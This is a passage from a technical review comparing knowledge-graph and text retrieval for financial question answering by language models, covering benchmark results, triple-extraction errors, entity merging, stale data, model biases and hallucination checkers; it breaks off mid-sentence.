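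Arun and colleagues built their test from a graph of annual reports by S&P 100 companies for 2022 to 2024. They looked for common chains of two or three links, such as one from a company to a raw material it depends on, and from there to an event that has caused a shortage of that material. A language model then wrote questions from the passages behind each chain. The researchers released 555 questions and ran their experiments on 150 of the best-rated ones, all about financial or technology companies.

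Each model answered from three kinds of evidence. The first was only the passages that the graph linked to the question. The second added the five pages before and after each passage to imitate text retrieval, and the third also mixed in irrelevant pages. Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored the answers from 0 to 10 against the reference answers.

| Model | Exact passages | Five pages either side | With irrelevant pages too | Gain from exact passages over five pages either side |
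|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.09 | 7.12 | 6.97 | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.75 | 6.46 | 6.69 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.23 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.03 | 5.77 | 5.81 | 39% |

The exact passages raised the scores by 24% on average and cut the text the models read by about 85%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also preferred the exact passages for every model.

This is weaker evidence for graph retrieval than it looks, because neither method searched for anything. The graph version received the passages from which the questions came, so it could not retrieve the wrong ones. A real graph search would sometimes pick the wrong company or stop one link too early. The text version also gave the models more than 12,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), whereas ordinary text retrieval returns a handful of short passages.

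The experiment therefore measures how much surrounding text hurts a model that already has the right evidence. Even that effect is puzzling, because adding about 5,000 tokens of irrelevant pages slightly raised the scores of three of the four models. One possible reason is that the reference answers rely on the exact passages, so a model that reads the neighbouring pages might add true details that the judge can't find in the reference.

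Text retrieval did much better than graph retrieval in a test where the systems did have to search. In *FinSage*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2025) wrote 75 questions about the car maker Lotus Technology, based on 12 of its filings. The questions had an average of 8.7 relevant passages each. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. FinSage, the researchers' own text retrieval system, passed on 82.7% of the questions, compared with 42.5% for GraphRAG and 13.7% for LightRAG, a lighter graph system.

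But the systems were prepared very differently. Wang and colleagues trained FinSage's re-ranker, which sorts passages by relevance, on filings from a single company, and trained a second component on their dataset for that company. GraphRAG extracted only organisations, people, places and events. It had no entity type for a car model, a sales figure or a financial quarter, although the questions covered products and sales. The researchers also left out GraphRAG's optional step for extracting factual claims.

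The result is good evidence that GraphRAG with general settings does badly on company filings. It doesn't show how a graph designed for finance would do, or how FinSage would do without its training. The pass rates for GraphRAG and LightRAG also don't match whole numbers of questions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Comparisons across companies

Chen and colleagues ran the best direct comparison of the two methods, using 2,327 questions based on 179 annual reports from 87 large American companies. They compared plain text retrieval with GraphRAG, RAPTOR (which arranges passages in a tree under increasingly broad summaries), and their own system, HC-RAG. All the systems used the same answering model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

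| | Plain text retrieval | GraphRAG | RAPTOR | HC-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filings (word overlap) | 38.7 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| Three or more filings (word overlap) | 24.3 | 38.6 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| Change from year to year (exact match) | 35.2 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 57.2 |
| Comparison of companies (exact match) | 28.6 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 52.8 |
| Industry trend (word overlap) | 31.4 | 45.7 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
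| All questions (word overlap) | 39.8 | 49.3 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 22.3 | 16.8 | 15.4 | 11.3 |

Word overlap here is the F1 score, which rises as an answer shares more words with the reference. This is lenient for finance, because an answer with the wrong figure can still score well. If the reference is "profit rose 12%" and the model writes "profit rose 21%", two of the three words match and the answer scores 67%. Exact match would give it zero. The paper lists one hallucination rate for each system but doesn't state which of its five benchmarks the rate comes from.

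GraphRAG beat plain text retrieval by about 14 points on questions that needed several filings and by 9.5 points overall. About a third of the questions needed several filings, so its lead on the rest was probably around seven points. GraphRAG also beat RAPTOR on every type of multi-filing question in the table but scored lower overall, so it must have done worse than RAPTOR on single-filing questions. These results fit the idea that links between entities help most when the evidence is scattered.

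HC-RAG's first place is harder to credit to a knowledge graph. Its nodes are filings, sections, passages and tables, plus labels for company, year, sector and financial metric. Most of its links record where a piece of text sits in a report or which reports share a label. Unlike FinKario, it doesn't extract events or causes. When Chen and colleagues removed the links between filings, word overlap on questions about several documents fell from 58.7 to 40.9. That is a large drop, but a table of companies and years could provide much the same links.

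Another doubt about HC-RAG's results is that its table score probably accepts the right kind of table from the wrong filing. Among its top five results, HC-RAG found the right filing for 45% of all questions and the right table for 90% of questions about tables, which are about half the total. If a table counted only when it came from the right filing, table questions would account for nearly all the successes in finding filings, leaving almost none for the other questions. Retrieving another company's balance sheet would be a serious error for an investor.

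Of the 100 questions Bastakoti and colleagues wrote, 70 were about relations between companies. Across all 100, answers based on the graph mentioned more of the expected companies (92.4% compared with 86.0%), a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The graph also made answers more relevant, especially on a sample of 17 relational questions, where the relevance score rose from 0.70 to 0.86. This score measures whether an answer addresses the question, not whether it is true.

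The two versions performed about equally on measures closer to factual accuracy. Their answers were equally similar to the reference answers, and in the 17-question sample, the evidence supported 85% of claims with text retrieval and 84% with graph retrieval. GPT-4o-mini, the model under test, also wrote the reference answers, which makes the similarity score less informative.

The graph version also read 79% more text, an average of 1,711 tokens compared with 955 for the text version. A model that reads passages about more companies will naturally mention more companies. To isolate the effect of the graph, the researchers would have to let the text version retrieve the same amount of text.

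The links are also questionable. Each one is meant to show that one company influences another, but its strength is the gap between the positive and negative sentiment scores, which measures the tone of the news. An article that is negative about two companies could produce a strong link even if neither affects the other, and a model that relied on the link might report an influence that no source describes.

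### Zero hallucinations in 75 answers

*Beyond Vector Search*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference, makes the strongest claim for graphs. It tests systems on the October 2025 Beige Book, a Federal Reserve report on business conditions in each of its districts. The report describes matters such as the labour market in nearly identical terms across districts, so a search by meaning struggles to tell the districts apart.

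Their system finds the entities in the text, merges duplicates and links each entity to the passages about it. To answer a question, it follows those links to the relevant passages. The graph works as an index, and the model still answers from text. The researchers compared the system with two versions of text retrieval on 75 questions, some of which compared districts or sectors. The strict score counts only fully correct answers, and the lenient score also accepts partly correct ones. The results below are converted into numbers of answers.

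| System | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph index | 68 (90.7%) | 7 | 0 |
| Simple RAG | 54 (72.0%) | 9 | 12 |
| Deep RAG | 49 (65.3%) | 15 | 11 |

The graph's lead is too large to put down to luck. If the graph and Simple RAG were equally likely to give wrong answers, the chance that all 12 wrong answers would come from Simple RAG would be less than one in a thousand.

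The researchers conclude that their system "produced zero hallucinations", but no errors in 75 answers doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the system hallucinates in a share *p* of answers, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of 75 clean answers in a row is

$$(1 - p)^{75}$$

If *p* were 2%, this would happen about 22% of the time. If *p* were 4%, it would still happen almost 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual upper limit:

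$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/75} \approx 0.039$$

The test is therefore compatible with any hallucination rate up to about 3.9%. At that rate, about 20 of every 500 answers would contain a hallucination. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 300 answers in a row without a hallucination.

The calculation also assumes that the 75 questions are typical of what users will ask. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and all concern one edition of one report. A system that never mixes up Federal Reserve districts could still mix up companies, because there are thousands of them and their names change and overlap.

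The gain may not require a graph either. The Beige Book has a separate section for each district, so a program could label every passage with its district and search only the districts in the question. The researchers compared their graph with ordinary text retrieval, so it is unclear whether text retrieval with this filter would do as well.

### Summaries of a whole collection

GraphRAG's cluster summaries are meant for questions about a whole collection, but Edge and colleagues' favourable test of them didn't use financial documents.

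The closest evidence in finance comes from the industry-trend questions in Chen and colleagues' results, where GraphRAG scored 45.7 and plain text retrieval 31.4. Those questions draw on several filings rather than a whole collection. No financial comparison seems to check summaries of a whole collection for themes the documents don't contain. Such a check would be hard, because a person would have to read the whole collection to show that the documents don't contain a theme.

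### What else could explain the gains

The Beige Book and *HC-RAG* results suggest that much of the benefit comes from knowing which company, period or section a passage belongs to. Text retrieval can use this information too. Wang and colleagues had a model summarise each section of a filing, attached the summary to every passage in that section, and let the search match summaries as well as passages. This raised the share of relevant passages found from 81.9% to 85.7%, while the search returned fewer passages. With all of FinSage's additions, none of which was a graph, the share reached 92.5%.

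A fair comparison would give the text system the same labels, the same amount of text and as much tuning as the graph system. None of these studies did all three. Any advantage for the graph would then have to come from relationships that labels can't express, such as who supplies whom or which event caused which result. Those relationships are also the most relevant to unsupported causal claims, which none of the comparisons measured separately.

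The researchers' own system also won in each of the FinSage, Beige Book and HC-RAG tests. One of these systems used text retrieval and the other two used some kind of graph. People tend to put more effort into the system they are building than into its rivals.

Graph retrieval can also do worse than text retrieval because the graph contains too little information. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (Islam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 31 documents for small businesses, mostly about cybersecurity, using three small models. The graph had 1,896 nodes and 2,563 triples. Evidence from text retrieval scored 0.94 for relevance, while evidence from the graph scored between 0.23 and 0.24. Islam and colleagues attribute this partly to the small collection, which left few connections to follow in the graph.

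That explanation matters for finance because FinKario's graph is even sparser, with about 0.7 triples per entity compared with about 1.4 in the small-business graph.

The rest of the small-business results are less reliable. Graph answers were limited to 128 tokens and four sentences, while text answers could run to 512 tokens, which would make the graph answers less complete whatever the evidence. The hallucination-risk scores match those for ROUGE-L recall, a quite different measure, to four decimal places. They also conflict with the faithfulness scores. For the Llama model with text retrieval, about 28% of the answer was scored as supported by the evidence and 0.3% as unverifiable. These should add up to roughly 100%, so at least one is wrong.

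### What stronger models change

Most of these tests use small or old models. In Arun and colleagues' results, the gain from exact passages over long page windows fell from 39% to 25% between the smaller and larger Qwen models, and from 20% to 14% between the two GPT-OSS models. All four models scored about the same with exact passages, but the larger ones did much better with long page windows because they were better at finding the answer in the text.

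If that trend continues, a strong model that can read whole filings might gain little accuracy from a graph. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving one of today's best models both a full set of filings and a graph of them.

Sarin and colleagues come closest to a modern test. They used GPT-5.4 to build a graph from FinanceBench's documents and to answer the benchmark's 150 public questions from it. GPT-5.5 graded 123 of the answers (82%) correct. The system searched only the graph of the document that held the answer, so it never had to choose the right company. If the first search didn't return enough, the model received that document's entire graph.

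The paper has no text retrieval baseline, so the result doesn't show whether retrieving passages from the same document would have worked as well. The researchers list possible causes for the 27 wrong answers, such as facts missing from the graph and errors in calculation, but don't report how many errors each one caused.

Models may also score well on FinanceBench because they remember the answers from training. Its filings date from 2015 to 2023, and the questions have been public since 2023. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) warns that public benchmarks overlap with models' training data, which makes it hard to tell recall from successful retrieval. This overlap would also shrink the measured difference between any two retrieval methods, because a model that remembers an answer can get it right with either one.

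Newer systems also search repeatedly, with the model using each result to decide what to look for next. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) compares text and graph retrieval in such systems, using general rather than financial questions. Repeated searching narrowed the gap between the two, but graphs remained stronger and more consistent on questions that link several facts. Text retrieval was competitive on ordinary questions and took fewer resources to set up.

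For the question about a raw material shortage, for example, a model with text search could first look up which material the company depends on and then search for news about that material. A graph stores both links in advance, which makes them easier to inspect, but the chain is incomplete if the graph's builders failed to extract either one.

Finding more evidence also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services and Cisco, compares nine set-ups, from plain text retrieval to systems that combine graphs with repeated searching. Wider retrieval did not improve the answers in proportion, so scores for retrieval alone exaggerate the benefit of the advanced methods. Similarly, Bastakoti and colleagues' graph retrieved more of the expected companies, but the answers were no closer to the reference.

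The amount of computing required may therefore matter more than accuracy as models improve. Chen and colleagues measured 7.6 minutes to index each filing for GraphRAG and 1.2 minutes for plain text retrieval, or almost 23 hours compared with less than four for their 179 filings. A graph can make up for some of this by giving the model less to read for each question, as in Arun and colleagues' test. But this depends on the design, and Bastakoti and colleagues' graph gave the model more to read for every question.

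## What happens when the graph is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

A language model that turns reports into triples can hallucinate in the same ways as one that answers questions. But an extraction error stays in the graph, where the system can retrieve it for any later question about the company involved.

Suppose a newspaper item of 9 May 2026 contains the sentence "Dunmarrow Pumps has bought a 30% stake in Tarn Filters." The extracting model leaves out the percentage and writes this triple:

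| Subject | Relation | Object | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmarrow Pumps | acquired | Tarn Filters | 9 May 2026 |

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* that models confused part ownership with acquisition on REFinD, a collection of financial texts with labelled relations.

A program then checks the triple. Both companies exist, "acquired" is a permitted relation between companies, the date is right, and the sentence attached as evidence appears in the newspaper, so the triple enters the graph.

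Three months later, an investor asks how much Dunmarrow's sales will grow next year. The search follows the "acquired" edge to Tarn Filters, which has yearly sales of £40 million. The model answers that the purchase will add £40 million to Dunmarrow's sales, and cites the newspaper. A program that checks this answer against the graph will find support for the purchase. But a company doesn't normally count the sales of a firm in which it holds only 30%, so the forecast is £40 million too high. To find the error, the investor would have to read the sentence in the newspaper.

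### How many triples are wrong?

Arun and colleagues tested three ways of building FinReflectKG, the graph behind their multi-step questions, from the 2024 annual reports of S&P 100 companies. In the simplest, the model Qwen2.5-72B read each passage once and wrote triples. The second added a step in which the model reread its triples next to the passage, standardised the names and removed duplicates and invalid entries. In the reflection method, one prompt was used to find faults and another to correct them, and these steps repeated until no faults remained or the program reached a limit. For example, one triple from Nvidia's report began with "We", and the feedback was to use NVDA instead.

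The researchers then checked the triples against four rules. A triple had to name its subject specifically, keep names to five words or fewer, and use entity and relation types from the schema. With reflection, 64.8% of triples passed all four, compared with 42.3% for a single reading. But none of these rules tests whether the text supports a triple, and the false triple about Tarn Filters would pass them all.

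Dimino, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *FinReflectKG-EvalBench*, later had three language models judge the triples against the passages they came from.

| | One reading | Second reading to tidy up | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples that the passage supports | 85.1% | 75.9% | 84.8% |
| Triples that are specific and exact | 60.6% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Score for covering the passage's main facts | 58.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |

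Even with the best method, about 15% of the triples had no support in their passage. Reflection improved coverage and schema use but not support, perhaps because its fault-finding prompt mainly checks labels and relevance.

These errors compound when a question links several facts. If 85% of triples are correct and errors are independent, a chain of two triples is entirely correct about 72% of the time (0.85²) and a chain of three about 61%. Graph retrieval seems to help most with such questions, so false triples could cancel much of its advantage.

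The 15% is a rough figure. The judges were told to reject doubtful triples and ignore outside knowledge, so some of the rejected triples are probably true. But the instructions list a wrong amount, such as $2 billion for a $1 billion deal, as a fault of exactness, so the support score may miss some false figures. The judges agreed closely with one another, but Dimino and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove they were right.

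Sarin and colleagues, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, report a much cleaner graph, the one they built from FinanceBench's filings with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 judged whether the source text supported its nodes and edges. Their accuracy score gives more weight to edges, because a relationship is a stronger claim than the mention of a name:

$$FA = 0.4\,P_V + 0.6\,P_E$$

Here $P_V$ and $P_E$ are the shares of nodes and edges that the source text supports. The graph scored 97%. The newer model probably explains part of the difference from FinReflectKG, and the pipeline is also stricter. A program rejects figures without a value, relations between the wrong types of thing, and standard legal wording. Each node and edge keeps its page number and a supporting excerpt. But the two tests used different documents, judges and rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

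Sarin and colleagues' graph got 95% on their overall quality score, which combines seven measures, including factual accuracy. They also required at least 95% of nodes and edges to fit the schema and at least 95% to have a complete record of their source, and the graph reached 99% on both. They propose testing whether questions are answered more accurately for documents with better scores, but report no result, so it is unclear how much a better score improves the answers.

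### FIRME's errors and its list of aliases

Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026), of the asset manager Vanguard, measured invented relationships and wrong names separately in *FIRME*. Their system tracks the products and topics that investors discuss from month to month. They tested it on records of investor calls and on earnings calls from 297 S&P 500 companies.

For each relationship, the model must copy a piece of the transcript as evidence. The relationship counts as hallucinated if the copied text isn't in the transcript, or if the product or topic isn't in the copied text. A normalisation error is a match between words in the transcript and the wrong standard name, such as putting "muni bond" under corporate bonds.

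| Calls | Extractor | Model | Hallucinated relationships | Normalisation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor calls | FIRME | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Investor calls | FIRME | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 7.74% |
| Earnings calls | FIRME | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Earnings calls | FIRME | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.87% | 22.16% |
| Earnings calls | GraphRAG | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.5% | 17.0% |

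On the earnings calls, with the same model, FIRME hallucinated about half as often as GraphRAG but matched names wrongly more often. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of relationships with at least one of them is nearly the same for both:

$$\text{FIRME: } 1 - (1 - 0.0587)(1 - 0.2216) \approx 0.267$$

$$\text{GraphRAG: } 1 - (1 - 0.115)(1 - 0.170) \approx 0.265$$

For FIRME with Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about 10%, so the choice of model mattered more than the extractor. The hallucination test may also favour FIRME, because FIRME's instructions require word-for-word quotations, while GraphRAG normally paraphrases relationships.

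The false triple about Tarn Filters would pass both checks, since the quotation is genuine and contains the right name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't assess whether the quoted text supports the stated relation. So the true error rates are probably higher than the table shows.

FIRME matches names using a registry with one entry for each product or topic. Each entry has a fixed identifier, a standard name and a list of aliases. A program looks for a name among the identifiers, then the standard names, then the aliases. If all three searches fail, a language model scores the name from 0 to 1 against every entry of the same type. If the best match scores at least 0.8, the program accepts it and adds the name to that entry's aliases. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

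A higher matching threshold produces fewer but more accurate matches. In a trial on names that the program couldn't match by itself, a threshold of 0.7 produced matches for 42% of the names, and reviewers judged 85% of those matches correct. At 0.8, 36% of the names were matched, and about 95% of the matches were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.9 halved the number of matches and improved their accuracy by only one percentage point.

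Two people also checked 200 relationships in each of four settings, without seeing the system's choices. In the setting that used earnings calls and Opus 4.6, 130 of the 200 had come up in earlier periods. FIRME linked 115 of these to the right earlier record and made three wrong links. Without the aliases, it made 82 right links and six wrong ones. Exact name matching made no wrong links but only 28 right ones.

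With GPT-5.4-mini, aliases raised the number of correct links from 48 to 77 out of 100, but wrong links also rose from 9 to 13. When FIRME links a name to the wrong entry, it adds the name to that entry's aliases, so later facts under that name go to the wrong entry too.

The audit doesn't test whether FIRME can tell companies apart, because each earnings call already comes with the company's identifier. Supplying the identifier in advance is also the safest arrangement for a graph of stock codes.

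### Two companies in one node, or one company in several

When a graph's sources don't share an identifier, a program has to match the records that describe the same company. De Meer Pardo, Lehmann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *GraLMatch*, using records from about ten data providers such as Bloomberg and Reuters. A matching program can easily confuse CrowdStrike, which sells security software, with CrowdStreet, which sells property investments, because their names are so similar.

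One false match can corrupt many records. If ten providers each have a record for Dunmarrow Pumps and another for Dunmarrow Energy, one wrong link between the two groups puts all 20 records in one group and creates 100 false pairs. An investor who asks about the pump maker could then get the energy company's stock code, cited to a genuine source.

Identifiers don't always prevent this. After a takeover, a data provider may overwrite the acquired company's Legal Entity Identifier, a code for the company itself, with the buyer's. A program that matches companies by this code alone would then treat the two as one. Providers also update their records at different times, so the same code can refer to different companies in different databases.

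A stricter schema can catch some bad merges by flagging any company with two stock codes on the same exchange. A person would still have to review the flags, because some companies list two classes of shares, as Alphabet does with GOOGL and GOOG. Links to the source passages make a bad merge easier to undo, because each passage still shows the original company name.

Sarin and colleagues reduce the risk by including the company in the identity of most nodes, so one company's "Revenue" cannot merge with another's. The graph scored 99% for telling entities apart. But FinanceBench covers only 40 American companies, and a graph of thousands of companies would contain many more similar names.

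The opposite error is to split one company across several nodes. A filing by Apple may call it "Apple Inc.", "the company", "we" or "AAPL". Arun and colleagues have the model replace these with the ticker, and at least 99.9% of their triples passed the rule against vague subjects. But their correction process handles one filing at a time, so it only partly resolves differences in naming between filings.

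Suppose the graph links the purchase of Quill Valves to "Dunmarrow Pumps plc" and the stake in Tarn Filters to a separate node, "Dunmarrow". If an investor asks about all of Dunmarrow's deals in 2026, the search may find only one node and return one deal. Every claim in the answer would be correct, so a check of individual claims would find nothing wrong. Dates and source links don't help with a fact that the search never reached, but a schema that requires an identifier on every company node would help, because two nodes with the same ISIN are probably duplicates.

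### Wrong years and restated figures

An annual report usually shows figures for several years side by side. If Dunmarrow's revenue was £280 million in 2024 and £310 million in 2025, a model that reads the wrong column could store £280 million for 2025 in the graph. An investor would then see no growth between the two years.

The triples in the original FinReflectKG had no dates. Arun and colleagues planned to add them, and they describe a later version as indexed by time. Dates keep the figures for different years apart, but a triple with the wrong date may look more reliable than one with no date. A link to the source page at least lets a person check which column a figure came from.

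Sarin and colleagues store each period's value separately and merge financial figures only if their reporting periods are compatible. Their graph scored 95% for dates, which means about one in twenty dated items contained an error. The date score makes up only 5% of the overall quality score, so if it fell from 95% to 50%, the overall score would drop by about two points to 93%, still above the required 92.75%. For investment questions, correct dates should probably be a fixed requirement too.

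A restated figure is harder, because the old number was an accurate copy of what the company published. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, an amended filing lowers a company's operating profit from $200,000 to $150,000. The graph should return the new figure for a query made today but keep the old one, because a backtest must use what investors knew at the time. Each fact therefore needs both the period it describes and its publication date.

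When two sources disagree, Sarin and colleagues keep both values and treat the one with the higher confidence score as the main value. That score reflects confidence in the extraction, so an old profit figure could remain the main value if the original filing was easier to read. Preferring the latest filing would be safer for questions about the present.

A correction also has to reach everything that used the old figure. If the company's sales were $1 million, its operating margin falls from 20% to 15%, and any stored summary that mentions 20% is now wrong. GraphRAG has the same problem because it writes its cluster reports before anyone asks a question. The survey describes MemoRepair, a method that follows recorded links from a corrected fact to the outputs that used it, but it can't find an output if the system never recorded the link.

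### Facts that never reached the graph

Models leave out many facts during extraction, far more than they invent. In a test of FIRME's extractor, Opus 4.6 wrote a text from each extracted graph, and a model then built a second graph from that text. On the earnings calls, the second graph had 78% of the first graph's relationships when Opus 4.6 built it and 73% when GPT-5.4-mini did. About 97% or more of the relationships in the second graph were in the first graph or had support in the text. Some of the loss may have happened when Opus 4.6 wrote the text.

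Arun and colleagues noticed that smaller models often missed relationships in tables, which contain many of a filing's key figures.

A missing fact can also make the rest of the graph misleading. The survey describes a British case from UBO-Bench, a test of AI agents that trace who owns a company. Every ownership chain ended with a named shareholder, which met an agent's rule for stopping. But a separate filing stated that the company hadn't identified one of the people who controlled it. The agents noticed this gap more often when instructed to keep such cases open.

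A graph also lacks any events newer than its last update. Haier Biomedical and Shanghai RAAS dropped their planned merger in January 2025. A graph last updated in December 2024 would still contain the plan, and a model could describe the merger as under way and cite a real article. Many financial graphs have this weakness. In Li and colleagues' comparison of earlier graphs, T-FinKB adds new facts over time, but FR2KG, KGEEF and FEEKG do not.

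If a triple has a date, the model can be instructed to include it in its answer, for example "as of December 2024". The system should also show when it last updated the graph, because otherwise a user can't tell whether nothing has happened since that date or the graph is missing newer information.

FIRME gives less weight to relationships that haven't been mentioned recently. Each one starts with a strength of 0.5. It gains 0.2, up to 1, in every period when it is mentioned again, and loses 20% of its strength in every period when it isn't. After three periods without a mention, about half remains (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This decay suits an investor's interests and might suit merger plans, but not stock codes, which don't become less accurate when nobody mentions them. Zhang and colleagues suggest different decay rates for different relations as future work. They also note that FIRME can't distinguish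 a lost interest from a missing record.

### Opinions and forecasts stored as facts

A perfectly extracted graph is still only as reliable as its sources. FinKario's information comes from brokers, so it holds ratings, target prices and analysts' explanations of company results. The target price of 438 yuan for BYD correctly records a broker's opinion, but it doesn't show what the shares are worth, and even the most accurate broker in FinKario's backtest was often wrong.

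A stricter schema can keep opinions separate from reported facts. Sarin and colleagues' schema has a "Guidance" type for forward-looking statements, which includes the period each forecast covers. FinKario has no such type among its attributes. It does store the research firm behind each report, but the firm and the target price are separate facts about the stock. If two brokers published reports on the same day, those facts alone wouldn't show which target belonged to which broker. Storing the broker, forecast and date together would let the model write "the broker expects 438 yuan" instead of presenting the figure as the share's value.

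None of these measures helps when the source is wrong. Founder Securities reported a State Council meeting on 7 June 2026 that never took place. A graph built from that report would store the event with a valid type, a date and a link to the passage, and the passage would support it. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the date with the government's record of its meetings.

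## Does the model stick to the facts it retrieves, and can checkers tell?

Even if the graph is right and the search finds the right part of it, the answer can be wrong because the model may pick the wrong triple or rely on its training instead of the evidence. Developers often add a checker, a program that reads the answer and flags claims that the evidence doesn't support. Checkers also make mistakes, and giving them triples can make them less accurate.

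### Right triples, wrong answers

In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled answers from Readi, ToG (Think-on-Graph) and StructGPT, three systems in which a language model reasons over a knowledge graph. The questions came from three general-knowledge datasets. Two people judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained a hallucination.

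One question was to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The answer was MarketMakers, and the retrieved triples listed PLS Inc as its sponsor and "business conference" as its type. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event with the same sponsor, because it "sounds like a business-focused event". A model asked for Dunmarrow's competitors could make the same mistake by choosing a company because its name contains "Pumps".

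The 29.65% also includes other kinds of error, because an answer counted as hallucinated if any statement in it lacked support in the triples or contradicted known facts. Some of these answers may have been wrong because the search missed a triple. The answers also seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same questions to the much larger Qwen3-235B, the average share of exactly correct answers across the nine combinations of system and question set rose from 61% to 69%. They don't report a hallucination rate for the larger model.

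### When the evidence contradicts the model's memory

Newer models usually follow the text they are given even when it is false, at least for simple facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

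If a model copies false statements this readily, it will probably copy a stock code from a graph too, whether the code is right or wrong.

The models followed the false sentence less often after they had already answered from memory. When it came in a second message as a new source that disagreed with their answer, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models were more likely to keep their own answer when the fact was about a well-known subject. The model's memory was usually the better source in these tests, but after a company changes its ticker, that memory is out of date and keeping the remembered answer is a mistake. A system that retrieves the ticker before the model's first answer would avoid most of this conflict.

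Whether the models followed the document also depended on their instructions. They followed the same false sentence almost every time when told to rely only on the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A prompt that asks for the model's expert opinion on a stock could therefore weaken the effect of the retrieved facts.

Working something out from supplied facts is harder than copying one. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on this by replacing the names in documents with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards 50%, then partly recovered when every name was fictitious. Part of the models' apparent skill at reading documents therefore comes from already knowing about their subjects. If this holds for company filings, models will reason worst about little-known companies, whose facts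 they most need to retrieve.

### When the model already has a view of the stock

An investment recommendation leaves more room for the model's prior opinions than a stock code does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell each share, and each reason predicted a 5% price move. The models then had to choose between buying and selling, ten times per stock, with the reasons in random order. The preference score for a stock is

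$$\pi_s = \left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|$$

where $N_{\text{buy}}$ and $N_{\text{sell}}$ count the two choices. A score of 1 means that the model made the same choice every time. A model that tossed a coin would score about 0.25 on average, because ten tosses often split unevenly.

Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the industry, and DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84. Since the evidence was balanced, these two models' choices must have come largely from something else, such as what they had learned about the company. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, much closer to what random choice would give.

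Lee and colleagues also conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. The score doesn't show that, because it doesn't distinguish buying from selling. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. It was more consistent about the large ones, but it could have been consistently selling them.

They then took the group of stocks on which each model had the strongest preference and gave the model more evidence against that preference than for it. When the models saw only opposing evidence, they changed their choice almost every time. When they also saw some supporting evidence, they changed it much less often, even though there were still more opposing reasons than supporting ones. In a related test on investment styles, most models switched less than 60% of the time even when the opposing evidence predicted a 15% move and the supporting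 evidence only 5%.

This is good evidence that prior opinions affect recommendations, but weaker evidence that models ignore retrieved facts. The reasons were fictional, such as a rumoured quantum computing service from Microsoft, and a sceptical analyst might discount them too. The models also could not choose to hold the share. Lee and colleagues add that the test suits reasoning models poorly, because they can simply compare the predicted percentages.

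In *Your AI, On a Dial*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) changed a model's leaning directly by adding a constant to a single neuron, one of the many numbers a model computes as it processes text. This moved the choices steadily towards buying or selling in all five open models they tested. Setting Llama 4 Scout to neutral changed 32.5% of its decisions on identical evidence. When the models ran their own searches, the setting also changed what they searched for and which evidence they selected.

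A model with a strong leaning could therefore write a one-sided recommendation that passes a claim-by-claim check.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow evidence too readily when it is only an opinion. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models agreed with analysts' ratings much more often when the ratings appeared in the text they read, and also tested them with fake ratings. FinKario's graph stores brokers' ratings and target prices, so some of its forecasts may just repeat the brokers'.

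### Scoring a checker

*FinReflectKG - HalluBench* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is the most relevant test of checkers on graph-based financial answers. It uses the same extraction method as FinReflectKG, the graph of annual reports in which about 15% of triples lacked support in their source passage, and which Sarmah and Pasquali also worked on. The new test covers 2024 annual reports from S&P 100 companies. Qwen3-235B received a page and five to seven triples extracted from it, then wrote questions and answers from them. For each answer, it also named the triple and the lines of text it had relied on.

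Nine people then labelled the answers. Of the 755 that remained after filtering, 513 (68%) were grounded and 242 (32%) were hallucinated. The researchers ran six kinds of checker on these answers, once with only the page of text and once with the triples added.

They scored the checkers mainly by F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). F1 combines precision, which here is the share of answers called grounded that really are grounded, with recall, the share of grounded answers that the checker recognises as such:

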